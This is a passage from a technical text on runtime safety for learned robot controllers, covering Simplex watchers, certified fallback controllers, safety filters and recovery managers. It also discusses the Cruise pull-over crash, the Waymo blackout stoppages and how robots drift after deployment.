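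For a linear system, $\dot{x} = Ax$, where *A* describes the robot with the fallback in control, a common choice is $V(x) = x^\top P x$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = x^\top (A^\top P + PA)\,x = -x^\top Q\,x.$$

The engineers pick a matrix *Q* that makes $x^\top Qx$ positive for every nonzero *x*, and solve for *P*. The level sets of *V* are ellipsoids. Real robots behave linearly only near the target state, so the engineers must then use the full nonlinear model to check how far from that state *V* keeps decreasing. An ellipsoid also leaves out the corners of an irregular recoverable set.

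Reachability analysis can follow a more irregular boundary of the recoverable set. A program divides the states into cells and, for each cell, calculates an outer bound on the paths the robot could take under the fallback. If the bound contains only safe states and ends inside a set already known to be stable, the program adds the cell to the recoverable set. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries the pieces. The bounds grow at each step because the program encloses a curved set of states in a simpler, slightly larger shape, so it may reject some recoverable cells.

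Certifying a fallback controller takes a lot of computing. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to certify one setting of one controller. Their model had only two state variables, a wheeled robot's distance from its path and its heading error. An arm with seven joints has at least 14, a position and a velocity for each joint. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two variables and 100 trillion for 14. Splitting only the cells that need it reduces the number, but verified fallbacks are still much easier to obtain for carts and pendulums than for arms that handle objects.

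### What the guarantee depends on

Let *R* be a set of safe states that the fallback never leaves, whatever disturbance occurs within a stated bound. Before the watcher accepts an action *u*, it calculates $F_\tau(\hat x, u)$, all the states that the robot might pass through before the fallback could next take over. This calculation starts from the estimated state $\hat x$ and allows for estimation error and disturbances. The watcher accepts the action only if

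$$F_\tau(\hat x, u) \subseteq R.$$

The robot provably stays in *R*. It starts there, and every accepted action keeps it there. When an action fails the test, the fallback takes over from a state in *R* and keeps the robot there from then on.

Nothing in this argument depends on the learned policy. The alarm thresholds in the previous section need recalibration after a new version is activated, but a Simplex guarantee carries over to any version that sends its commands through the same watcher. The assumptions all concern the rest of the system:

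- The model must match the real robot, including its load, motors and floor. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Their variant addresses software and physical failures that occur together.
- Disturbances must stay within the bound. A harder push than the engineers allowed for can take the robot out of *R* whichever controller is active.
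- The error in the estimated state must also have a known limit. If the cart is half a metre closer to the wall than its sensors indicate, the correct formula gives the wrong answer.
- Switching must always finish within *τ*, so the longest delay matters and the average doesn't.
- The watcher and the fallback must continue to run correctly and on time when the policy's software crashes or an attacker takes it over.

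Nesti and colleagues address the last assumption with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in one under Linux, while the watcher and the fallback run in a second, which also controls the motors.

### Changing the action instead of the controller

A safety filter doesn't hand control to a second controller. At every step it takes the policy's action $u_\pi$ and finds the nearest action that keeps the robot safe:

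$$\min_u \|u-u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The barrier function *h* measures the remaining safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe set. The constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller.

A filter would gradually lower the cart's maximum speed as it approached an obstacle, reaching 0.94 m/s at half a metre by the formula above. A Simplex watcher would leave the speed at 1.5 m/s until the cart was 1.01 metres away, and then the fallback would stop it. The filter leaves more of the task to the policy, but Jäger and colleagues list several drawbacks. It has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, and for many nonlinear robots nobody can guarantee that the solution will arrive in time. The constraint may also switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, making the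 movement jerky and wearing the motors.

A system can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This avoids a sudden switch, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the policy steers left around a box and the fallback steers right, the averaged command may send the robot straight into it.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines. The first was a rotary inverted pendulum, a pole that stays upright only while a motor keeps moving the arm beneath it. The learned policy was a network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The fallback was a standard linear controller, and an ellipsoid approximated its recoverable set. Every 2 milliseconds, the watcher calculated $x^\top P x$, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. In the test shown in the paper, a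 strong push made the policy lose control, and the watcher switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole before the policy resumed.

Their watcher tested only the current state. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires testing the predicted next state, since one bad command could carry the pole out of the recoverable set before the next check, but they omitted the prediction to save computing time. They argued that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set and noted that the problem had never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. These results are good evidence for the pendulum but do not prove that the fallback will always recover it.

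The longest measured delay for a full cycle, including the network and communication between virtual machines, was 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The watcher therefore also checks that the policy's output is fresh, and can switch to the fallback if Linux misses a deadline.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. Its wheels slipped on the floor, so Nesti and colleagues set its safety distances by experiment. They defined three zones around obstacles. The safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the policy could resume. The outer and middle zones work like a safety filter, so only the inner zone triggers a full switch.

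The rover stopped in time when Nesti and colleagues drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the policy's speed commands to a maximum of 2 m/s, the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop, because the zones slowed it near the walls. These individual demonstrations don't give a failure rate. The sideways distances are also less well supported than the forward one. Nesti and colleagues kept them small to avoid needless stops in a corridor only about two metres wide, and relied on the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, which an attack like the simulated one removes.

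### Recoverable sets that are too small, and switches that come too late

An overly cautious recoverable set makes the fallback take over when the policy could safely have continued. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways on a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path.

One method starts by calculating a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. A set that is valid for every possible bend can contain only the states that all of these sets share. During a run, the robot therefore estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the sets for the upcoming bends, which have more states in common. The guarantee then depends on the curvature estimate. Averaging over many points on the path filters out noise, but it can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is.

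They also use two fallback controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and has a larger recoverable set, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The policy keeps control as long as either could recover the robot. In simulation, they reversed the policy's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setup. When only the slower fallback was available, it took over at an average of 0.41 metres from the path. The faster one alone took over at 0.39 metres. With both available, the average rose to 0.44 metres, so the policy kept control 3 to 5 centimetres farther from the path. No run went beyond the one-metre limit.

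In that simulation, the robot's motion matched the model exactly, and the watcher only needed to predict one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead, but this was not enough on the real robot. Jäger and colleagues repeated the fault tests on circular paths with three curvatures, using each fallback alone and then both together. The table shows the sum of their counts for each prediction time.

| Prediction time | Fallback takeovers | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from path |
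|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

These are the cart's late switches, measured on hardware. The real robot has wheel slip, motor delays and limited acceleration, which the model left out, so it often could no longer recover by the time the fallback took effect. Predicting further ahead triggers the switch earlier, which compensates for the missing physics, but the engineers found the right prediction time by trial and error, so the proof no longer covers it. If the takeovers were independent, zero violations in 70 takeovers would still be compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Jäger and colleagues suggest including the missing effects in the offline analysis, which would replace trial and error with a certified margin.

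All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when both fallbacks were available. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to switching directly to the faster controller during a recovery. The second fallback therefore gave the policy more room to act in simulation but added a transition that could fail on the real robot.

They then used the system with a policy trained by behaviour cloning from recordings of a person driving the robot. The robot drove an outdoor urban course three times with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. Excluding switches at the start and end of the course, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path. This shows that the parts work together, but three runs without a violation can't rule out a violation rate as high as 63%, so the fault tests are stronger evidence. The watcher was fast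 enough, taking 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds of the 50 available.

### Handing control back

If the same boundary triggered switches both to and from the fallback controller, a robot near it could alternate rapidly between controllers. Each switch can jolt the motors, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the learned policy loses control at one boundary and regains it only at a second boundary well inside the first.

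On the pendulum, the fallback took over when $x^\top Px$ reached 1 and returned control to the learned policy when it fell below 0.1. Because this value grows with the square of the distance from balance, the state had to return to within about 32% of the boundary's distance from balance. Nesti and colleagues chose the 0.1 threshold from experience. A lower threshold keeps the policy out of use for longer, while a higher one makes repeated switching more likely.

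Jäger and colleagues return control once the robot enters a small ellipsoid around the path, where they have proved the fallback stable. Shrinking this region to 90% and 80% of its certified level had no systematic effect, because it already lay well inside the boundary at which the fallback takes over. The watcher allows a switch between the two fallbacks only if the new one has a shorter certified recovery time, which limits the number of switches in a recovery.

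Hysteresis doesn't prevent slow alternation between the policy and the fallback. If the policy has a lasting fault, such as a steering error after a bad update, it will take the robot out of the recoverable set each time it regains control. Limiting the number of times the policy can regain control in a run would end this cycle, as would requiring a person to approve the restart, the rule used for the rover. A policy that plans in action chunks should also discard its old chunk and plan again from current observations, since the fallback will have moved the robot.

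### Planning so that a fallback stays possible

A drone's controller has to consider the fallback before the drone reaches a busy road, or the drone may have to land there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this into model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short distance ahead, executes the beginning of the plan, and then plans again.

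The planner makes two plans at each step. The normal plan carries out the task using the learned perception system. The fallback plan must bring the robot into a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that stay reliable when the learned perception fails. If no such fallback plan exists, the planner changes the normal plan as little as possible until one does. A drone, for example, might take a longer route over fields.

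The recovery set $\mathcal X_R$ is a part of the safe states that a simple recovery policy $\pi_R$ never leaves:

$$f\big(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w\big) \in \mathcal X_R \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal X_R,\ w \in \mathcal W.$$

Here *f* gives the next state, *g*(*x*) is the reliable measurement, and *w* is any disturbance within the bound $\mathcal W$. A drone standing in a field with its motors off is in the recovery set, because it doesn't need an obstacle detector to avoid a mid-air collision. The larger recoverable set also includes the states from which the drone can still reach the field and land.

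Many Simplex designs and safety filters assume that the state estimate always has a known accuracy. Sinha and colleagues assume this only under normal conditions, and use a watcher to detect when the estimate's error exceeds a set limit. A larger limit forces the normal plan to leave wider margins for error, but a smaller one makes the robot abandon its task more often. They set the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction that covers a whole run, so that the robot stays safe with at least a chosen probability. Unlike the false-alarm bounds in the previous section, this calibration needs examples of perception failures, which they propose to collect in a few trials before the robot starts work in a new place.

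Sinha and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using a vision network trained on clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The new method let them certify the aircraft's safety in unfamiliar conditions using orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the network would have needed. They also tested the planner on a simulated quadrotor, so the evidence for fallback-safe planning comes from simulation.

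AESOP, a later system by Sinha, Pavone and colleagues, allows for the time it takes to choose a fallback. A fast check flags an unfamiliar scene, and a slower language model then selects among several fallbacks, such as different landing sites. Until the model has answered, the planner keeps the robot on a path from which every fallback remains possible. If the answer took 14 seconds, as GPT-4o's did in Agia's tests, a drone flying at 5 m/s would have to keep every fallback possible for 70 metres.

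### When both controllers depend on the same perception

A fallback gives little protection if the same error affects both the policy and the watcher. If both use a learned detector that misses a box in the corridor, the watcher will calculate that the cart has plenty of room. The obvious remedy is to give the watcher and the fallback a separate source of information. On the rover, the watcher and the fallback used only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, while the policy's software could also use a camera. The separation was incomplete because the policy steered by the same LiDAR distances, so a glass door that the LiDAR failed to register would have affected all three.

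Perception Simplex applies this remedy to self-driving cars. It runs a simple geometric obstacle detector, whose limits engineers can prove, alongside the learned one. The simple detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned detector misses an obstacle that the simple one finds, the car brakes to a halt. But the simple detector can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may also brake for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

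To reduce such stops, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use learned outputs, but only where this preserves the original guarantee, which covers only failures of the learned obstacle detector. The layer can use lane detection because lane and obstacle detection don't use each other's outputs, so a fault in obstacle detection can't affect lane detection. It can't use the output of an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its backup.

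If lane and obstacle detection fail together, neither design gives a guarantee, but the new one is riskier. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, $f_2$ the chance that an uncorrected obstacle fault does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane fault disables the safety layer. The overall chance of an unsafe action is then $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

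with Synergistic Simplex. With $f_1$ = 0.5, $f_2$ = 1 and $f_3$ = 0.5, for example, the risk rises from 50% to 75%, compared with 100% without a safety layer.

How often the two fail together is therefore important. Bansal and colleagues call two outputs independent if neither feeds the other, but such outputs can still fail from a common cause. In their test system, a single learned driving model produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or heavy rain might well disturb both. Their experiments don't test this, because they assume correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

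### When a safe stop ends the task

Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 10 runs per system in each of two situations. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying the driving commands from a run on an empty road. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the learned driver without a safety layer crashed every time. Both Simplex designs avoided every crash, but neither car finished its route because a run ended once the car made an emergency stop.

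In the second situation, the obstacle stood in the next lane, out of the car's way. The learned driver alone finished all 10 runs. With Perception Simplex, the car finished one, because it kept stopping for the obstacle. Synergistic Simplex used the lane information to ease off the accelerator instead of braking, and the car finished seven. Those seven runs took about 15 seconds each, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

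Synergistic Simplex can also tell the planner where the missed obstacle is and let it propose a new route before the safety layer takes over. The learned driver in CARLA couldn't accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this feature in another simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The two parts of the design have not yet worked together in one system.

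A command can also be safe at every moment and still make the task impossible. The laboratory's cart might avoid every collision but take such a long detour that its samples become too warm to use. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this problem on a simulated highway. They introduced faulty high-level commands that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its fuel budget. They tested each method in 108 runs.

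A Simplex watcher that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no protection. Tsai and Hariri then added a watcher that predicts both the car's movement and the mission's progress, and rejects a command if the mission could no longer succeed. This raised the completion rate to 73%. Without this prediction, a watcher that checked only the current state of the mission detected 41% of the faults, but the completion rate stayed at 44% because the watcher often intervened too late to save the mission.

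## Fallback when no verified safe controller exists

For many learned robots, engineers can't prove that a fallback is safe the way they can for a cart that only has to brake. Either stopping doesn't make the robot safe, or its safety depends on things left out of the model used in the proof.

### Why stopping may not be safe

Locking the vial arm's joints keeps the arm stable, but the vial can still fall from the gripper. Whether it does depends on friction, the vial's angle and how far it has already slipped, none of which the joint sensors measure. A proof that the arm comes to rest within a tenth of a second therefore doesn't show that the vial is safe. A power failure adds another danger, because some grippers need power to hold on.

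A walking robot can't freeze in mid-step, because its body is already falling towards the next foothold. A common simplified model treats the body as a point mass that moves forward at speed *v* and constant height *h* on weightless legs. The robot can come to rest above its next foothold only if the foot lands at a distance

$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the body, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.6 m/s and a height of half a metre, this distance is about 14 centimetres. If the foot lands short, the error doubles roughly every 0.16 seconds. The fallback therefore has to finish the step, and it works only if there is firm ground in the right place.

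For a vehicle in traffic, safety also depends on what other people do. If a car stops in its lane, another driver may hit it, or it may block an ambulance. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that an automated car should reach after a problem. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates the safety of this state, since the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

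### What each response requires

Without a proof, engineers have to choose among responses that are safe in some states and harmful in others.

Freezing is the simplest fallback. It suits a robot that is stable at rest, when nothing is moving towards it and waiting won't make the situation worse. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a rack keeps pressing, and if it freezes while holding an open vial at an angle, the vial keeps leaking.

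Retreating means moving to a safer place, for example by raising the arm or pulling a car over to the kerb. It requires a clear path and correct information about anything caught on the robot. If a vial has jammed in the rack, an arm that backs away may snap the vial or pull the rack off the bench.

A retry requires that the failed attempt left the scene mostly unchanged. Engineers usually limit the number of attempts because each failure makes it more likely that the next attempt will fail too. Suppose that 10% of vials are jammed and can't be lifted, while the arm has an 80% chance of lifting any other vial on each attempt. The chance that the vial is jammed rises from 10% to 36% after one failure, 74% after two and 93% after three, so a fourth attempt has only about a 5% chance of working. Each attempt may also crack the glass. Retrying is especially unlikely to help with a policy like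 π0, which tends to repeat a failed grasp unchanged.

Developers can also train a separate recovery skill on demonstrations that begin in failed states, such as a vial lying on its side. This skill can handle situations for which nobody could write a fixed manoeuvre. But it is another learned policy, so it may move wrongly when the state differs from its training examples, and engineers can only find out which states it recovers from by running trials.

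The robot can also return to an earlier safe state, perhaps by retracing its path. That state must still be safe and the way back still clear. If a technician has since put a bottle where the arm was, retracing the path will knock it over.

Human takeover can range from answering a question to steering the robot directly. The person needs a working connection, enough information to understand the scene, and time to act, so one of the other responses has to keep the robot safe until the person takes over. Takeover can cause harm if the person acts on an old image or the robot moves before the person is ready.

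### A watcher and recovery manager in simulation

A robot that can respond to a failure in several ways needs a rule for choosing among them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for robots whose planner calls separate skills, such as navigation or grasping. The planner can't command the motors directly. Its requests go through a software layer that checks them in advance, monitors each skill while it runs and responds when something goes wrong.

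Each skill has a machine-readable description that lists the conditions that must hold before and after the skill runs, the permissions it needs, its risk level and how to undo it. In the example for grasping, the object must be visible and the arm ready beforehand, and the object should be secured afterward. To undo the grasp, the robot releases the object and retracts the arm.

An execution watcher follows progress, elapsed time, the number of retries, sensor readings and changes in the surroundings. The type of problem determines what happens next:

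- If a skill has used up its retries, the system refers the decision to a person.
- If a skill ends without the expected result, the recovery manager starts a recovery action.
- If a person enters the workspace, the robot pauses.
- If the motion becomes unstable, the robot returns to an earlier safe state. (Qin and colleagues call this "rollback", but it doesn't involve an earlier software version.)

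The recovery manager chooses its action based on the type of failure, the risk, the surroundings, the authority people currently hold and whether the skill can be undone. After a failed grasp in simulation, it may retry. If a real robot fails in the same way while holding a fragile object, the manager may pause the robot and prompt a person to confirm the next step.

The grasping example also shows a weakness of listing only one way to undo a skill. Releasing the vial is sensible while it stands in the rack, but releasing it after the arm has lifted it drops it. The description would need a different undo action for each stage of the grasp.

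Qin and colleagues tested the system in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using an arm on a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials for each method on each task and introduced problems such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone and a person coming too close. The full system detected 61% of these violations, and the robot continued unsafely after 22%. When each skill had only its own internal checks, the figures were 35% and 65%. In separate trials with failed grasps, blocked paths and similar faults, the full system recovered 91% of the time, compared with 58% with internal checks alone and 33% with no checks.

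They then removed one component at a time. The full system's results differ slightly here because they come from a separate set of trials.

| System | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59% | 24% | 93% |
| Without the watcher | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Without the recovery manager | 58% | 25% | 31% |
| Without human approval | 61% | 22% | 92% |

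Without the recovery manager, recovery fell to about the level of a robot with no checks. Removing human approval mainly weakened the checks before a skill starts, which then blocked 79% of unauthorised actions, down from 97%.

In the second row, the system had no watcher and detected nothing, yet it still recovered in 90% of the recovery trials. A real robot can't begin to recover from a failure that nothing has detected, so these trials appear to have given each failure directly to the recovery manager. They measure how well recovery works once the system has the right information, and don't test the watcher and the recovery manager together.

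An even more basic limitation of the detection rate is that the simulated watcher detects each violation with a probability Qin and colleagues set in advance, rather than recognising it from sensor data. The probability ranged from 0.3 in the most permissive surroundings to 0.9 in the strictest and averaged 0.6, which is why the measured rate was near 61%. When they raised the setting from 0 to 1 everywhere, detection rose from 0% to 96%. They acknowledge that a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms, but this test doesn't measure those.

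The 22% rate of unsafe continuation may also be too low. With the setting at 0, the watcher detected nothing, yet the robot continued unsafely after only 80% of violations. A sixth of the violations were people coming too close, which the watcher ignores unless its setting exceeds 0.7. These figures are consistent with the simulation not counting the ignored intrusions as unsafe. Counting them would raise the 22% to about 35%. Across all surroundings, the watcher detected only 25% of intrusions, its lowest rate for any type of violation.

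Returning to an earlier safe state succeeded in 53% of cases. Some skills, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to undo, and the simulation assigned the others a success rate of 88% to 92% per attempt. The human approvals were also random signals, so the tests show that the system blocks unapproved actions but do not measure how well people would decide. Qin and colleagues leave real-robot tests to future work.

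One design halts all actions if the supervising software itself crashes. The paper describing it acknowledges that this could cause failures in time-critical work. A walking robot that halted mid-step, for example, would fall over.

### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath.

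The pull-over was a fallback manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either pulled the car over or kept it still after a collision, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence from a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. The times below are measured from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian.

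| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, and drags her about 20 feet (6 metres). |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the motion. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi. |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi. |
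| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to a final stop. |

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the fallback worked as designed, but for the wrong kind of collision. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact and didn't detect that she was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The software responded to the wheel slip without having to identify what was causing the resistance, and this probably limited the harm, since the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

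Human help came too late to prevent the movement because the taxi had stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Cruise (2024) filed a report with California's utilities regulator in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response. The report cites interview notes in which one remote operator recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps. Another saw that the taxi was already pulling over.

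Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that the update would have kept the taxi where it was. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation after Cruise had ceased operations. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), repeats Cruise's claim without reporting an independent test.

Such a fault is hard to find by driving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and the company's fleet had driven a little over 5 million. Fallbacks for rare events are rarely used, so most of the evidence about them has to come from staged tests and simulation.

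The case supports Koopman's argument that, after a collision, the software should establish where every nearby person is before the car moves, and that a brief wait for remote help is justified. A pull-over requires accurate information about what is around and under the vehicle, and an impact can make that information unreliable. One crash can't show that staying in the lane is always safer than pulling over. Pulling over could be safer on a fast road when no pedestrian is involved.

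### Waymo's confirmation requests

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

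Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm the choice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) carries a company statement that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a spike in requests led to delays that added to the congestion. A longer extract quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a backlog that caused such delays "in some cases".

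Waymo therefore confirms that the demand for remote confirmation contributed to the problem, but the size of that contribution is less clear. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how many cars waited for an answer, or for how long. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection can't receive an answer however many staff are available. Stanford CIS also notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Waymo named the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals as the main causes of the city's gridlock, but that explains the traffic as a whole, not why particular Waymo cars stopped.

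Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle 20 requests a minute, which is ample if 10 arrive. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait ten minutes. The waiting cars obstruct traffic and may create new situations that need human help.

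Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company also announced a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. This could reduce the number of requests, because a car informed of an outage has less need to assess each dark signal separately.

Human confirmation can work well for scattered problems and still fail when one event affects many robots at once. Operators of other fleets have to plan for the peak in confirmation requests, or give each robot a safe response that doesn't need a human answer. The power cut doesn't show that Waymo's cars could safely have crossed the remaining junctions without confirmation.

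### How the success rates combine

For a fallback to save a failing run, the alarm must come in time, the robot must still be in a recoverable state, and the fallback must work. If *A*, *R* and *F* stand for these three events, the chance that all of them occur is

$$P(A \cap R \cap F) = P(A)\,P(R \mid A)\,P(F \mid A, R).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the alarm is timely in 90% of failing runs, the state is recoverable in 85% of those, and the fallback works in 95% of the recoverable cases. Together, the alarm and fallback save 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 73%, of failing runs.

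Of 1,000 failing runs, 100 have no timely alarm. In another 135, the alarm is timely but the state is no longer recoverable. The fallback fails in 38 of the remaining 765, so 727 are saved. A perfect fallback would raise the share saved only from 73% to 77%. Making every state recoverable at the moment of a timely alarm would raise it to 86%, so the laboratory would gain more by moving the vials slowly and close to the bench than by perfecting the fallback.

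The second and third rates have to be conditional because runs that are difficult at one stage tend to be difficult at the others. A vial that slips suddenly is hard both to detect in time and to save, while a stalled arm is easy to detect and to save. If engineers had instead measured the 90%, 85% and 95% separately, each over all failing runs, the share saved could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, depending on how the three kinds of failure overlap. It would be 85% if every run with a late alarm or a faulty fallback were also unrecoverable, and 70% if no run had more than one of these problems.

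*Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports a 61% detection rate and a 91% recovery rate, but multiplying them doesn't estimate what share of failures the system would recover from. The recovery rate was 90% or more even when the watcher detected nothing, so it isn't conditional on an alarm. The two rates also come from experiments with different kinds of failure.

A common cause can lower all three rates at once. Glare on the vial arm's camera may delay the alarm, let the vial tilt further before the fallback starts, and then misdirect the fallback itself. If glare reduces each rate by a third, the chain saves about 22% of failing runs instead of 73%. If only one failing run in twenty occurs in glare, the yearly average is still 70%, so the drop in glare is easy to miss. In the Cruise crash, the loss of tracking affected both how the system assessed the collision and which fallback it chose. In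 San Francisco's power cut, the dark traffic signals both created the need for confirmation and overloaded the people who provided it.

Engineers can measure directly how often the whole chain works by causing failures on purpose and letting the watcher trigger the fallback. They should repeat some of these tests under conditions likely to make several parts fail together, such as glare or a lost connection. If the system safely handles 22 of 30 staged failures, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from about 54% to 88%.

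The 73% also does not account for what the fallback does after a false alarm. In the earlier example, out of 1,000 runs, the watcher correctly flags 18 failing ones and wrongly flags 49 good ones. If all 18 correct alarms come in time, the fallback saves about 15 vials. If it breaks a vial in 5% of the false alarms, it destroys two or three that would otherwise have survived. At a breakage rate of 30%, it would destroy about as many vials as it saved.

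## What drifts after activation and which signals show it

The rates engineers measure for a watcher and a fallback describe the robot as it was during the tests. Afterwards its finger pads wear, its camera shifts, and the laboratory gives it different vials. If the arm starts dropping more vials and doesn't recover, the laboratory has to notice the rise and then find the cause. Worn pads, a shifted camera mount and heat in the actuators can all change a robot's behaviour, but *Physical AI* points out that they need different remedies.

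### Six causes of a lasting change

A new version can do harm even if its neural network is sound. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned a Japanese festival dance. Training randomly varied the robot's physical parameters to make the policy robust, and some of this variation leaked into the settings stored with the finished network. The robot trembled, veered and fell, although the network was correct and no tool reported an error.

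A robot can also change without a new release if it keeps learning or stores notes from earlier runs. In a real-robot test in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, the researchers forced a round of training against their system's recommendation and used the resulting policy without checking it. The robot's success rate over 20 test runs was then 20%, compared with 40% for the original policy, though a gap of four runs could be due to chance. Stored notes may matter even when the policy's parameters stay fixed. On four simulated tasks, two systems ended with the same policy but different memories and histories, and their average success rates differed by 5.5 percentage points over 200 runs each, which could also be due to chance.

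Sensors and their calibration are a third cause. If a technician unplugs the vial arm's camera to clean it, the camera may have different settings when it is plugged back in. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), which tested four policies on a small arm, warns that exposure, white balance and similar settings can silently reset on reconnection.

Mechanical wear can change where a robot arm goes. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) models two such faults with a constant error δ in the joint angles. In both cases, if the policy commands angle *a*, the joint ends up at about *a* + δ. With an actuation bias, the encoder (the joint's angle sensor) reports the true position, so the error appears in the log. With a wrongly zeroed encoder, which wear often causes, the reading shifts too, so the log shows the joint exactly at the commanded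 angle. If the gripper is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves it by about a centimetre, enough to miss a cap.

The environment changes too. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested policies on a group of low-cost arms. During the evaluation, some objects wore out, including an eye-drop carton and the velcro in a cable task, and the room's light varied.

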